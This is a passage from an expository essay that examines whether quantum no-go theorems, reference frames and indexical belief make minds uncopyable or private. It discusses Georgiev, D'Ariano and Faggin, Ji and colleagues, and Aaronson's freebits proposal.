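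Bob cannot use this method to learn where Alice's vertical is. The relation between the spins stays the same when both rotate together, so it survives the averaging but contains no information about their orientation. Bartlett and colleagues cite a related warning by the physicist John Preskill about synchronising clocks. If the channel between Alice and Bob adds an unknown delay to her signal, Bob cannot separate that delay from the difference between their clocks, and standard quantum error correction will not help.

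### Sending a direction with a few spins

Suppose Bob knows that Alice's spins all point up along her vertical, and he wants to find out which direction that is. Physicists score his guess by its fidelity, (1 + cos χ)/2, where χ is the angle between his guess and the true direction. A perfect guess scores 1, the opposite direction scores 0, and random guesses average 1/2.

With one spin, Bob can measure along his own vertical and guess whichever direction he finds. If Alice's spin is at an angle θ from his vertical, he finds it up with probability cos²(θ/2), and guessing up then scores (1 + cos θ)/2, which is also cos²(θ/2). He finds it down with probability sin²(θ/2), and guessing down scores sin²(θ/2). His mean score is

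cos⁴(θ/2) + sin⁴(θ/2) = (1 + cos²θ)/2.

Over all directions in space, cos²θ averages 1/3, so the mean fidelity is 2/3.

With N parallel spins, Bob's best strategy is to measure them all together. His chance of being wrong by an angle χ is then proportional to cos²ᴺ(χ/2), so large errors become rare as N grows. Let u = cos²(χ/2), which is also his score. For directions picked at random, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the mean fidelity is

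F = ∫₀¹ (N + 1)uᴺ · u du = (N + 1)/(N + 2).

Two spins give a fidelity of 3/4, ten give about 0.92 and a hundred give about 0.99. Unlimited copies made from the same number of identical qubits have the same fidelities, because their accuracy also depends on how well someone can estimate the original state.

Alice can communicate a direction more accurately with two opposite spins than with two parallel ones. Gisin and Popescu, in *Spin flips and quantum information for anti-parallel spins*, found a mean fidelity of about 0.789 for opposite spins, compared with 0.75 for parallel ones. With ordinary arrows, turning one of the two upside down would make no difference, provided everyone knew the convention.

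Bob can't reproduce this advantage by flipping one of two parallel spins, because no physical process reverses a spin whose direction is unknown. With a single spin, he could get the same effect by swapping the labels "up" and "down" on his detector. But the best measurement on two spins measures them jointly, so the second spin has no separate labels to swap. Gisin and Popescu also point out that parallel pairs occupy only three of the four dimensions available to two spins, while opposite pairs occupy all four. This makes the opposite pairs easier to tell apart as a set, even though any two of them overlap as much as the corresponding parallel pairs.

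More spins allow greater gains. Peres and Scudo calculate that the best entangled states of N spins reduce the error, 1 − F, to about (2.4/(N + 3))² when N is large. For a hundred spins that is roughly 0.0005, compared with 0.01 for parallel spins. No finite number of spins reduces the error to zero. Handedness is easier to send because there are only two possibilities. Collins and colleagues describe two orthogonal states of four particles that are mirror images of each other and look the same from every angle. Alice can use them to tell Bob, with no chance of error, which hand is left. The states contain no information about her orientation.

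### Copying, writing down and changing carriers

Bob can copy the direction of an ordinary gyroscope by setting a second one parallel to it. An object that large can indicate a direction very precisely, and the comparison hardly disturbs it.

A small reference frame degrades more noticeably with use. *A no-broadcasting theorem for quantum asymmetry and coherence and a trade-off relation* (2018) considers someone whose only standard of direction is a quantum system of limited size. If she uses it to orient another system, she irreversibly disturbs the original. *Coherence and asymmetry cannot be broadcast* (2018) contains a proof that even weaker forms of this kind of copying require a reference system with infinitely many dimensions. Even a spacecraft's gyroscope is therefore disturbed when it passes on its direction, but it is so large that the disturbance is negligible. For a single spin,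 the limit of 5/6 on the fidelity of two copies applies in full.

The table compares four cases. "Unknown" means that the person holding the system has no separate record of how someone prepared it.

| | Can it be copied? | Can it be written as bits? | Does the carrier matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text | Yes | Yes | No |
| An unknown qubit | No | No | No, any two-state quantum system will do |
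| A gyroscope's direction | Yes, to very high accuracy | Only for a reader who shares a frame | Yes, it must point |
| One spin's unknown direction | No | No, even for a reader who shares a frame | Yes, it must point |

Information can therefore be uncopyable without being non-fungible, and vice versa. The state of an unknown qubit is fungible even though it cannot be copied. A gyroscope's direction is non-fungible but can be copied, and a glove's handedness is an even clearer example of this second kind. A factory can make any number of left-handed gloves from one sample, but no text can replace the sample for someone who shares no standard of left and right with the writer.

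The middle two rows also show why "it cannot be written as bits" is ambiguous. Nobody can extract the amplitudes of an unknown qubit from the qubit itself. Alice can easily measure a gyroscope's direction and record it as three numbers, but the numbers are useless to someone who does not know which way her axes point.

A single spin fits two entries in the table because it can serve as an ordinary qubit or as a pointer. If Alice teleports its state into the energy levels of an atom, the atom holds the right a and b, but its energy levels don't point in any direction. To recover the direction, Bob would have to transfer the state to another spin and align his axes with Alice's. Gisin similarly argues that teleportation cannot transmit handedness because it moves only abstract quantum information.

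So a theory that ties experience to a reference frame does not automatically make minds uncopyable.

### Does sharing a frame require sharing one already?

When Alice sends Bob a gyroscope, he has to find it among the other things in his laboratory and know which of its features to read. Fields and Marcianò argue that this already requires shared non-fungible information, so Alice and Bob can never start without any.

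In this account, an observer has a limited set of yes-or-no measurements. Some of these identify an object and others read its state. If Alice and Bob have the same measurements, sending the gyroscope works. But Bob might wonder whether the object he has identified is the one she sent. Alice could send a second object, such as a label, to help him, but he would then have to identify the label, and so on without end. She could instead send a description in bits.

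Fields and Marcianò argue that no such description is enough. To give a complete description, Alice would have to check every physical variable in her surroundings to find out whether it belongs to the gyroscope. Each check requires at least a minimum amount of energy, which she releases into her surroundings as heat. By the time she had checked everything, the heat would have disturbed the conditions that allowed her to pick out the gyroscope, and she could no longer be sure of identifying it again. Her description would always be incomplete, so Bob could not use it to prove that he had the right object.

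Fields and Marcianò then argue that Alice can send Bob a description of how she identifies things, but she cannot send the physical mechanism that identifies them without sending part of herself, such as her brain. They call these mechanisms internal reference frames and conclude that observers can share external frames only if they already share internal ones.

The argument is correct that the schemes for sending a direction assume Bob already knows that spins are coming, which particles they are and what Alice means by them. But the theorems concern what Alice and Bob can prove with a finite number of observations. They do not show that Bob has the wrong gyroscope, or that he needs a complete list of its parts before he can see which way it points.

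The argument also applies to ordinary text. Fields and Marcianò acknowledge that a string of bits has to travel in some object, which the receiver has to recognise as a message. They mention the recordings aboard the Voyager space probes, which might mean nothing to whoever finds them. If so, all communication depends on a shared background, not just communication about directions. The point about Alice's brain is weaker still. Nobody can email a voltmeter either, but an engineer can email the design, and someone else can build one that does the same job from different parts.

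### "I", "here" and "now"

Philosophers have found a similar gap between what a description contains and what someone needs to know. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail kept getting thicker. Eventually Perry realised that he was the shopper and stopped to rearrange the sack in his own cart.

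John Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Coming to believe "I am making a mess" changed his behaviour. The belief that John Perry is making a mess would not explain why he stopped, unless he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings back the word "I". A more detailed description does not help, because even if he were the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, he would still need to believe "I am that philosopher".

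"I", "here" and "now" are indexicals, words whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. In Perry's example for time, a professor knows a meeting starts at noon but sits in his office until he realises it starts now. In his example for place, two lost campers agree with every sentence in their guidebook but still disagree about where they are.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines a more extreme case. Two gods live in the same world and know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Yet neither knows which of the two he is.

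Lewis uses "proposition" to mean the set of possible worlds in which something is true, so learning a proposition rules out some of the worlds one might be living in. The gods have already ruled out every world but their own, so they have no more propositions to learn. Yet each would know more if he found out which god he was. Lewis concludes that the missing knowledge consists in ascribing a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain. Only one of the gods has this property, although both inhabit the same world, so it cannot be a fact about which world they inhabit.

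Sceptics deny that indexicals pose a special problem. They treat Perry's cases as examples of the philosopher Gottlob Frege's puzzle, in which someone believes that the morning star is bright but doubts that the evening star is, not knowing that both are Venus. Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that objective information is enough to solve Frege's puzzle but not the indexical one. A single fact about astronomy would correct the mistake about Venus, but the gods already know all the facts of that kind.

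In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) says many critics misread him. He meant that an indexical can be essential to conveying certain information. If a colleague dashes out saying "the meeting starts now", her words explain her hurry in a way that "the meeting starts at noon" would not. He did not claim that her belief must contain an inner word for "now". In his view, perception can provide such information without an inner word, as when someone sees a mug of beer on the table and thereby learns that there is a mug in front of him.

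### How far the likeness goes

The late professor's case most closely resembles that of reference frames. He cannot act on the "noon" in his timetable until he connects it with his own situation by looking at a clock. Similarly, Bob cannot use Alice's three numbers until he knows how her axes relate to his own. Both descriptions can be accurate and detailed and still leave out how they relate to the person reading them.

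The regress that Fields and Marcianò describe also has a parallel in Lewis's discussion of Rudolf Lingens, an example he takes from Perry. Lingens is an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he still does not know who or where he is. He can work it out only by combining what he reads with what he sees around him, and the belief "I am seeing this" is already indexical, so he needs some indexical knowledge to gain more.

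But the angle between two gyroscopes is an ordinary objective fact. A third party who could see both spaceships could measure Alice's direction against the labelled arms of Bob's ship and radio him the result in bits. So Bob lacks a proposition that someone else could give him, whereas Lewis's gods already know every true proposition about their world, including the angle between any two gyroscopes in it.

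Indexical information does not need a special carrier either. A message reading "You live on the tallest mountain" could end one god's ignorance, provided he realised that he was the one reading it. It could arrive as ink, sound or black and white balls, as long as the right god received it. Indexical information is therefore fungible in Bartlett and colleagues' sense.

The mental state behind an indexical belief can be copied. Perry separates the state a believer is in from what she believes by being in it, and two people can be in the same state while believing different things. He later called this feature "efficiency" and argued that evolution depends on it, because one design can serve millions of animals that each have to deal with their own surroundings. If a machine duplicated Perry's shopper at the moment he realised his mistake, and put the duplicate in a clean aisle with an undamaged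 sack, both would think "I am making a mess", but only the original would be right.

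## Theories that identify experience with quantum states

A machine could copy the mental state behind an indexical belief, so anyone who thinks minds cannot be copied must argue that experience depends on something else. The most direct proposal is that an experience is a quantum state. Its defenders start from the privacy of experience, suggesting that nobody can look into another person's mind for the same reason that nobody can read an unknown quantum state.

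### Georgiev's argument from privacy

Georgiev (2020), in *Inner privacy of conscious experiences and quantum information*, sets out the argument most fully. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Nobody can observe another person's experience, and nobody can put into words what an experience is like.
2. In a classical world, observers could in principle measure everything that exists and communicate the results as bits.
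3. So experience could not exist in a purely classical world.
4. Experience does exist, and physics covers everything that exists.
5. Quantum physics includes something real that nobody can observe or convert into bits, namely the state of a system.
6. So experience is the quantum information in the state of the brain.

Georgiev supports the first of the two claims in step 1 by imagining a woman born deaf who points a perfect brain scanner at a member of a concert audience. She could work out that the listener was hearing instruments, but not what they sound like. He supports the second by pointing out that telling a blind man about an obstacle does not make him see it. If words could convey what experiences are like, we could use them to restore missing senses.

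Step 5 relies on the fact that measuring a quantum system shows what state it is in afterwards, but not what state it was in before.

On this view, the brain is what a mind looks like from outside, as reconstructed from measurement results, and does not produce the mind. Georgiev (2020), in *Quantum information theoretic approach to the mind-brain problem*, pairs other quantum theorems with other features of minds. He argues that the no-cloning theorem protects the self from duplication and that entanglement joins many small experiences into one. No unitary operation turns every possible state into the same blank state, and he takes this to protect free will from outside interference.

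Georgiev makes a separate argument about causation in *Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness*. Suppose the brain follows deterministic equations that do not include experience. It would then behave the same whether or not it produced any experience, so experience would have no effects and natural selection could not favour it. He concludes that experience must already be among the things the equations describe. He grants that identifying experience with a classical brain state would also meet this requirement, but he rejects that option because classical states are observable, communicable and deterministic. His case for quantum states in particular therefore rests on the privacy of experience and on his belief that free will requires indeterminism.

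### Dr. Evil and his duplicates

Georgiev (2013), in *Quantum No-Go Theorems and Consciousness*, had already used the no-cloning theorem against a thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth when he receives a letter from people who never lie. They have made 99 duplicates of him, who have exactly his experiences and are reading the same letter, and they will torture any duplicate who does not surrender. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should take seriously the possibility that he is a duplicate, and should surrender. Georgiev replies that if Dr. Evil's mind depends on a quantum state, nobody could have made even one duplicate. He concludes that the concept of self-locating belief is "bogus".

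That conclusion is too strong, because Perry's shopper and Lewis's two gods lacked self-locating beliefs although nobody had duplicated them. Even in Elga's story, the threat requires only that a duplicate cannot tell that he is one, which might be true of an imperfect copy with Dr. Evil's memories. Dr. Evil could take comfort in the no-cloning theorem only if he could notice small differences in his own quantum state, and Georgiev holds that people do not know what quantum state they are in.

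Georgiev makes a similar point about personal identity. If a machine could duplicate a brain, one mind would exist in two places, which he considers paradoxical. If minds are quantum states, he says, a duplicate could appear only by a coincidence as unlikely as a brain forming spontaneously. A second instance of the same mind would therefore be extremely improbable but still possible.

Georgiev also applies the theorems to a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A controller monitors someone's decisions and will interfere only if she is about to choose something he does not want. If she chooses what he wants, she seems to have acted freely even though she could not have done otherwise. Georgiev objects that the controller could not monitor her quantum state without disturbing it. But as Georgiev says, inner speech consists of classical information, and a device could pick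 up the neural signals for a word before the person spoke it. A controller who could detect her decision in her inner speech might not need to monitor her quantum state.

### How much a quantum state can reveal

If nobody can read an experience, it is puzzling that people can talk about experiences. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a version of this problem. Children learn words such as "seeing" from adults who correct their mistakes, which seems impossible if the experiences are completely hidden. Georgiev answers with the Holevo bound, under which an observer can learn something about a quantum state, but not everything.

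Suppose Alice chooses a message x with probability pₓ and sends Bob a quantum system in the state ρₓ. Bob measures it and tries to work out which message she chose. However he measures it, the information he gains about x is at most

χ = S(ρ) − Σ pₓS(ρₓ),

where ρ is the average of the states Alice might send, weighted by their probabilities. The entropy S measures in bits how mixed a state is. It is 0 for a pure state and n for n qubits in a completely random state. Since S(ρ) cannot exceed n and the second term never increases the total, Bob can get at most n bits from n qubits. (The limit is higher if he and Alice already share entangled qubits.)

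For example, suppose Alice sends Bob one of four equally likely messages by preparing a single photon in the state |0⟩, |1⟩, |+⟩ or |−⟩. Specifying her message takes two bits. The average of the four states is an equal mixture of |0⟩ and |1⟩, so S(ρ) = 1. Each state is pure, so the second term is 0 and χ = 1. Bob can therefore learn at most one bit.

With a horizontal-or-vertical detector, Bob learns only half a bit. His result is equally likely to be horizontal or vertical, so it starts with one bit of uncertainty. Alice's message determines the result if she sent |0⟩ or |1⟩, but the result is still random if she sent |+⟩ or |−⟩. On average, half a bit of the uncertainty would remain even if he knew her message, so he learns the other half bit. If Alice had used only |0⟩ and |1⟩, he would have learned a full bit, but she would have had only two messages to choose from.

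A mind consisting of n qubits could thus report at most n bits about itself, but describing its state would generally take 2ⁿ amplitudes. Georgiev says this is why we can describe a sound as loud or unpleasant but cannot convey what it is like to hear it. Wittgenstein's problem would arise only if people could say nothing about an experience.

### D'Ariano and Faggin's theory

Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano and Federico Faggin reach a similar view by a different argument in *Hard Problem and Free Will* (2020). D'Ariano is a physicist at the University of Pavia, and Faggin helped design the first commercial microprocessor. Their first principle is that consciousness is a system's experience of its own information.

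D'Ariano and Faggin's second principle is that nobody can share an experience, even in theory. They take sharing information to mean copying it, and argue that anyone who can read information without disturbing it can also copy it, and vice versa. Someone who could read a state without disturbing it could keep reading until she knew everything about it, and then prepare copies. Conversely, someone with a copy could measure it and leave the original alone, which is the idea Park was testing. They cite a theorem that only classical information theory allows people to extract any information without disturbance. They conclude that experience must involve a non-classical kind of information, and choose the quantum kind because it is the best understood.

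D'Ariano and Faggin's third principle is that the state of a conscious system is pure. A person has one definite experience at a time, even if it is the experience of a blurred coin. An outsider who does not know what the person is experiencing has to describe the possibilities with a mixed state. They call the state itself "ontic" and the outsider's description "epistemic".

In D'Ariano and Faggin's theory, the qualities of experience, or qualia, are pure states that can combine. Purely as an illustration, they imagine a red arrow pointing up and a green arrow pointing down. If colour and direction each formed a superposition separately, the result might be a yellow arrow pointing sideways. An entangled superposition of the two arrows would instead be a completely new quale.

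Experience remains in quantum form for about a second in this theory, while long-term memory is classical, so people can recall something repeatedly without destroying the record. To store an experience, the brain measures its quantum state and records the results. To recall it, the brain uses the record to prepare an approximation of the original state. The best average fidelity is

F = (M + 1)/(M + d),

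where d is the number of perfectly distinguishable states the system has, and M is the number of identical instances of the state that the brain measures. For a single qubit, d is 2, and the limit is the same as for guessing a direction from M parallel spins.

For larger systems, recall would be very poor. D'Ariano and Faggin say that someone who glimpses an unfamiliar scene can answer only about a dozen yes-or-no questions about it better than chance. If an experience consisted of 12 qubits, d would be 4,096, and measuring a single instance would give a fidelity of about 0.0005. The brain would need to measure roughly 37,000 instances to reach a fidelity of 0.9.

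They suggest that attention supplies these extra instances by preparing the same state repeatedly. But under the no-cloning theorem, the brain cannot make them from a single unknown state. The brain would need a recipe for the state, like Alice's slip of paper, and anyone with that recipe and suitable equipment could prepare the same state elsewhere. The more faithfully the brain can remember an experience in this way, the less reason there is to think the experience cannot be copied.

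The same difficulty affects Georgiev's theory. Georgiev suggests that memories are classical instructions for returning the brain to one of a set of orthogonal states, which a machine can copy. He adds in his paper on privacy that the instructions would not work in a brain that had never had the experience. That may be true, but it would follow from differences between brains rather than from the no-cloning theorem.

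Both theories also need a criterion for where one mind ends and another begins. For D'Ariano and Faggin, a mind is a system that is in a pure state, evolves in a way that keeps it pure, and has no smaller part that meets the same conditions. Two entangled particles could belong to one mind, but neither could be a mind alone, because neither has a pure state of its own. Georgiev draws the boundary in much the same place.

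Entanglement spreads, which is a problem for these theories. If a brain is entangled with the skull and the air around it, it has no pure state, and the mind would have to include the skull and the air. To keep the whole universe from becoming a single mind, Georgiev adds a physical process called objective reduction, which breaks up entanglement once a system reaches a certain energy. D'Ariano and Faggin require all interactions between a mind and its surroundings to be classical. Neither requirement follows from the privacy of experience or from the no-go theorems, and experiments would have to determine whether brains could meet them.

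One test that D'Ariano and Faggin propose would look for correlations between separate parts of the brain that violate Bell inequalities. This would be very hard, because to rule out a signal between two points 3 centimetres apart, the measurements would have to take less than about a tenth of a nanosecond. Another test would look for pairs of experiences that exclude each other, as measurements of horizontal and diagonal polarisation do. Their example is Magic Eye pictures, in which a hidden shape appears to bulge or recede depending on how the viewer's eyes converge.

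Faggin's later claims go well beyond this theory. Closer To Truth's *Faggin's Quantum Information-Based Panpsychism* quotes him as writing in 2024 that people are "eternal, conscious beings rather than perishable bodies". The quantum theorems do not support this, since decoherence can easily destroy a pure state.

### Does privacy require quantum physics?

Step 2 of Georgiev's argument is open to question. In classical physics, a perfect scanner could tell an observer the position and momentum of every particle in a brain, but it would not put her own brain into the same state. The deaf scientist at the concert might lack only the right brain activity, which more data would not give her.

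Georgiev considers this reply through the example of Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has lived all her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision from books. When she first sees a red rose, she seems to learn something new. A defender of classical physics can say that she already knew which brain state she would be in, but had never been in it. Georgiev agrees but thinks this is beside the point, because once Mary has seen red, she remembers what it is like. If that memory were classical, someone could have written it out in bits and put it in one of her books.

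Someone could have done that, but reading the book would not have given Mary the memory. Reading a list of the strengths of someone's synapses does not give the reader's synapses those strengths. Information in a book reaches Mary's brain through reading, which might be the wrong way to give her the memory.

Georgiev's own work contains evidence that how information reaches the brain matters. Georgiev notes that electrodes in the visual cortex, fed with digitised signals from a camera, have restored some vision to people blinded by eye injuries. No spoken description of the scene could have done so. These cases show that bits can produce a visual experience where words cannot, which undermines the inference that if words cannot convey an experience, bits cannot either. They do not show that bits could introduce someone to colour for the first time, because these patients had been able to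 see before.

Quantum states do not explain Mary's case any better than classical states do. The theorem about converting states into bits applies only to unknown states. Suppose a physicist had somehow prepared the quantum state of a brain seeing red and written down all its amplitudes. Mary could read this complete description and still, it seems, not know what red looks like. Georgiev would answer that the symbols for a quantum state are not the state itself, but this is equally true of classical states. He makes a similar distinction in *Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness*, where he says that being what we are does not imply knowing what we are. If so, a classical brain could also be in a state that an observer fully understood but had never been in.

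### Electrons and puddles

An electron's state is just as unreadable as a brain's, so if being unreadable were enough for experience, electrons would have experiences. Georgiev, D'Ariano and Faggin all accept this. They are panpsychists, who hold that experience is a basic feature of the world and not something that only brains have. (A related view, quantum panprotopsychism, credits basic physical systems only with the ingredients of experience.)

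In liquid water, hydrogen bonds briefly join molecules into entangled clusters, and Georgiev concludes that each cluster has a mind that lasts a few picoseconds, or trillionths of a second. In his account, general anaesthetics break the entanglement that holds a mind together, leaving a vast number of tiny experiences in its place rather than no experience at all.

A panpsychist may accept this, but it means that privacy does not distinguish people from inanimate objects such as puddles. Georgiev says that memory and organisation make human consciousness special. Yet in his account, memories are classical records, and the signals that connect the brain with the senses and muscles are also classical. Much of what makes a mind human would then be accessible to ordinary neuroscience.

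The argument also does not show that digital computers contain no experience, since their electrons would have experiences like any others. Georgiev could still say that a computer has no large, unified mind because its parts do not share the right entanglement. But privacy alone does not support that conclusion, which depends on his account of how experiences combine.

Even if experiences and quantum states are both unobservable, they may be different things. Nobody can find out the exact bias of a coin that was tossed once and then melted down, but that is no reason to think its bias was an experience. Georgiev concedes that experiences and quantum states seem to be unobservable for different reasons. The mathematics of quantum theory implies that quantum states are unobservable, while we know from dealing with other people that we cannot observe their experiences. He presents the identification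 as a possibility worth exploring, and allows that it may be "incomplete and wanting".

The two kinds of privacy also differ. A headache is hidden from other people but obvious to the person who has it, whereas a quantum state is hidden from everyone, and even a mechanism inside the system cannot read it out. D'Ariano and Faggin address this by assuming, as a principle, that a system experiences its own state. This provides the inside view that the comparison needs, but they do not derive it from quantum theory.

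### A classical account of why words fail

Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, explain why experience is hard to describe without using quantum physics. They treat an experience as a pattern of activity across many neurons. Its richness is the amount of information in the pattern, and its ineffability is the amount that is missing from the memory or description of it. If X is the experience and Y is the description, the missing information is

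H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y),

where H(X) is the information in the experience and I(X;Y) is the amount that the description preserves. Suppose someone might see any of eight equally likely shades, four of them reds and four of them blues. It takes three bits to specify the shade. The word "red" or "blue" gives one bit, so two bits are missing.

Ji and colleagues argue that information is lost at several stages, including in working memory, which holds information for a few seconds. They suggest that working memory relies on attractors, which are stable patterns of activity that similar patterns turn into. Two slightly different experiences can therefore settle into the same attractor and leave the same memory. A word can then identify the attractor, but not the details that were lost.

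Some evidence suggests that brains simplify information in this way. Ji and colleagues describe a study of mice in which small groups of neurons in the auditory cortex switched abruptly between a few distinct responses to sound. A computer could identify the sound correctly 86.2% of the time from these responses alone, compared with 87.3% from the full activity. A few discrete patterns can therefore preserve most of the information needed to identify a sound, though this result does not show what the mice experienced.

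D'Ariano and Faggin quote figures that suggest even larger losses in human vision. About 10 billion bits per second reach the retina, 6 million leave the eye and 10,000 arrive at the main input layer of the visual cortex. Estimates for conscious awareness are 100 bits per second or less. Most of this reduction happens in ordinary neural pathways and can be described without quantum states.

Attractors could also explain why some experiences exclude each other. Ji and colleagues give the example of the Necker cube, a line drawing that people see in one of two orientations but never as a mixture. Brain activity may settle into one attractor and then jump to the other. Magic Eye pictures are an even weaker test of quantum theory, because viewers change what they see by moving their eyes, which changes the signals reaching their brains.

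Descriptions also depend on the listener. Ji and colleagues prove a result linking greater differences between two people's cognitive processing to greater ineffability. They use it to separate a lack of knowledge from a difference in how minds work. A classical physicist could use this distinction to explain Mary's case, since she may have all the facts but lack a brain that can turn them into the experience other people have.

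Ji and colleagues do not claim to fully explain why physical processes give rise to experience. Their account works best for experiences that are hard to describe because they contain so much detail. A plain patch of red contains very little detail, yet no description, however long, seems to capture how it looks. The Holevo bound does not explain this any better, because it too limits only the amount of information someone can extract.

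### How could reports of experience be accurate?

People can reliably say whether a light looks red or green, or whether a pain has stopped. Any theory in which experience is unreadable has to explain how they do this.

Suppose two experiences are pure quantum states with overlap s, and each is equally likely. The highest possible chance of correctly telling which one has occurred is

½(1 + √(1 − s²)).

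Given a single instance of either |0⟩ or |+⟩, the best chance of telling which it is is about 85%. If seeing red were |0⟩ and seeing green were |+⟩, nobody could name the colour from a single instance more reliably than that, however carefully they paid attention. The same limit would apply to the brain's own speech mechanisms and to an outside observer.

If people can reliably report the difference between two experiences, the corresponding states must be orthogonal or nearly so, and a machine could copy them perfectly or nearly perfectly. Georgiev partly agrees, saying that people can communicate something meaningful about experiences that come from orthogonal states. His theory therefore implies that nobody can reliably report the part of experience that cannot be copied.

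A remaining question is why anyone believes in this uncopyable part. When people say that their experience is richer than their words, that report needs a cause too. Georgiev can point out that the quantum state affects behaviour, because it determines the probabilities of different outcomes through the Born rule. This would give experience some influence over what people say, but it would not explain why their reports are accurate, since a state can affect the probability that someone says a sentence without making the sentence true.

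D'Ariano and Faggin reply that poor recall does not mean that experience is poor. They argue that consciousness is about living through an experience and grasping its meaning, which does not require storing every detail. This is possible, but any evidence that experience is richer than memory has to come from what people remember or report.

Ji and colleagues can explain such reports more directly. In their account, the amount of information lost between an experience and its description depends on brain activity, so the brain can estimate how much the description leaves out. Someone who says "there was more to it than I can tell you" could then be saying so because it is true.

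## Aaronson's proposal: minds that cannot be copied, predicted or reset

The no-cloning theorem might make it impossible to duplicate a mind even if experiences are not quantum states. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Scott Aaronson accepts the conventional view that the brain computes and stores information classically. But if microscopic quantum details sometimes affect whether a neuron fires, then copying a person exactly, or predicting what she will do, might require details that nobody can copy.

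Aaronson presents this as speculation and says he is sceptical of it. He claims only that the idea is not obviously wrong and that evidence could refute it. The essay concerns freedom and personal identity, and he tries to leave consciousness out of it. He made a separate suggestion about consciousness in a 2014 talk.

### What is puzzling about copyable minds

According to Aaronson, no test could distinguish a perfect predictor of someone's actions from a second copy of her, because both would respond to every situation exactly as she would. Anyone who believes perfect prediction is possible therefore faces puzzles about duplicates. Suppose, for example, that a climber makes a backup of herself before a dangerous expedition and comes home safely. It is hard to say whether destroying the backup would be murder, suicide or neither.

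Aaronson adapts another puzzle from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An experimenter anaesthetises a volunteer in a white room and tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she wakes him. If it lands heads, she puts a thousand copies of him in a thousand identical white rooms and wakes them all. The volunteer wakes in a white room and has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Many people answer 1/2, because the coin was fair.

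Now suppose the experimenter paints 999 of the thousand rooms blue. If the coin landed heads, only one copy in a thousand sees white, so a volunteer who wakes in a white room has learned something. If he starts from 1/2, Bayes' rule gives

P(heads | white) = (1/2 × 1/1000) / (1/2 × 1/1000 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/1001.

He must then be almost certain that a fair coin landed tails. He could bring the answer back to 1/2 by counting copies and starting from odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads. But then he should have been almost certain of heads when all the rooms were white, so nobody can consistently answer 1/2 both times.

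Duplicates also matter in Newcomb's paradox. A predictor offers someone two boxes, and she may open the first or both. The second always contains $1,000. The first contains $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that she would open only that one, and nothing otherwise. The predictor has never been wrong. Opening both seems better because the money is already in place, yet people who open only the first get more. Aaronson would open only the first. He reasons that such a reliable predictor must be running a copy of him, and that for all he knows he is the copy. If so, his choice affects what goes into the box through ordinary cause and effect.

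These puzzles would not arise if minds could not be copied, but Aaronson says the puzzles are not evidence that copying is impossible. He leaves that question to science. Knight (2025), in *The Incompatibility of Special Relativity and Conscious State Duplication*, instead argues on logical grounds that duplicating a conscious state would conflict with relativity.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

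Aaronson uses "freedom" to mean a strong kind of unpredictability. A system lacks freedom if some physically possible technology would let an observer learn enough about it, without destroying it, to give accurate probabilities for everything it might do.

Quantum randomness alone does not provide the kind of unpredictability Aaronson's proposal requires. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can calculate the probability that it will decay in any given period. If a robot used such atoms to make random choices, replacing the atoms with a computer's random-number generator would hardly take away its free will.

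Aaronson looks instead to Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which people have no agreed way to express as a probability. Reasonable people may never agree, for example, on the probability that humans will contact extraterrestrials within 500 years, whereas almost everyone would give a probability of 1/2 that the Dow Jones average three weeks from now will end in an even digit. A range of probabilities can represent Knightian uncertainty. A lender might say that a homeowner's chance of defaulting is between 0.1 and 0.3, and refuse to be more specific.

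Some defenders of Bayesian probability reply that everyone has a precise probability for everything, revealed by the bets they would accept. Aaronson answers that this assumes a rational person will always take one side of any bet. The lender might decline both sides of a bet at odds corresponding to 0.2. Even if everyone did have precise probabilities, two people could start from different ones, and they could not use Bayes' rule to determine who was right.

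### Freebits

The laws of physics describe how the universe changes but not how it began, so Aaronson looks for Knightian uncertainty in the universe's initial quantum state. He calls a qubit a freebit if even the most complete physical description of it leaves Knightian uncertainty. For a photon in a known state, an observer can calculate the exact probability that a detector will register horizontal polarization. For a freebit, she could at best give a range of probabilities, and she would describe it with a set of density matrices instead of one.

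A freebit has to be a qubit, because an observer could read an unknown classical bit and leave it unchanged. It also has to come from the early universe without depending on anything that someone could have measured along the way. For example, if the polarisation of a laser beam drifts unpredictably, an observer could still examine the laser and work out the state of the photons it will emit. Aaronson calls such a measurable cause a past macroscopic determinant, and a qubit that has one is not a freebit.

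Nobody knows whether freebits exist. One candidate is the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation from the early universe, because many of its photons have travelled undisturbed for most of cosmic history. But hot matter emitted them about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and that matter might count as a macroscopic determinant. If these photons were the only freebits, people would also seem to lose their freedom in a deep mine, where the radiation cannot reach them. Aaronson concludes that the photons could supply only some of the freebits.

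Calling a choice free because it depends on the state of the universe at the Big Bang may seem odd, since nobody chose that state. Aaronson borrows a reply from the philosopher Carl Hoefer. The basic equations of physics work in both directions of time, so we can treat a decision as explaining the earlier state of the photon that tipped it, instead of the other way round. To avoid the paradoxes of time travel, Aaronson allows this only for microscopic facts, and only if they have no other effects. He justifies the second restriction with the no-cloning theorem, since two separate effects would amount to two independent measurements of one unknown state.

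### From a photon to a decision

A freebit could affect a decision through chaos, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. In Aaronson's example, an electron in the brain absorbs a photon. This slightly alters the paths of molecules near a sodium channel, one of the pores that control whether a neuron fires. The channel opens, the neuron fires, other neurons follow, and the person makes a different choice. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the brain's noise has a quantum origin.

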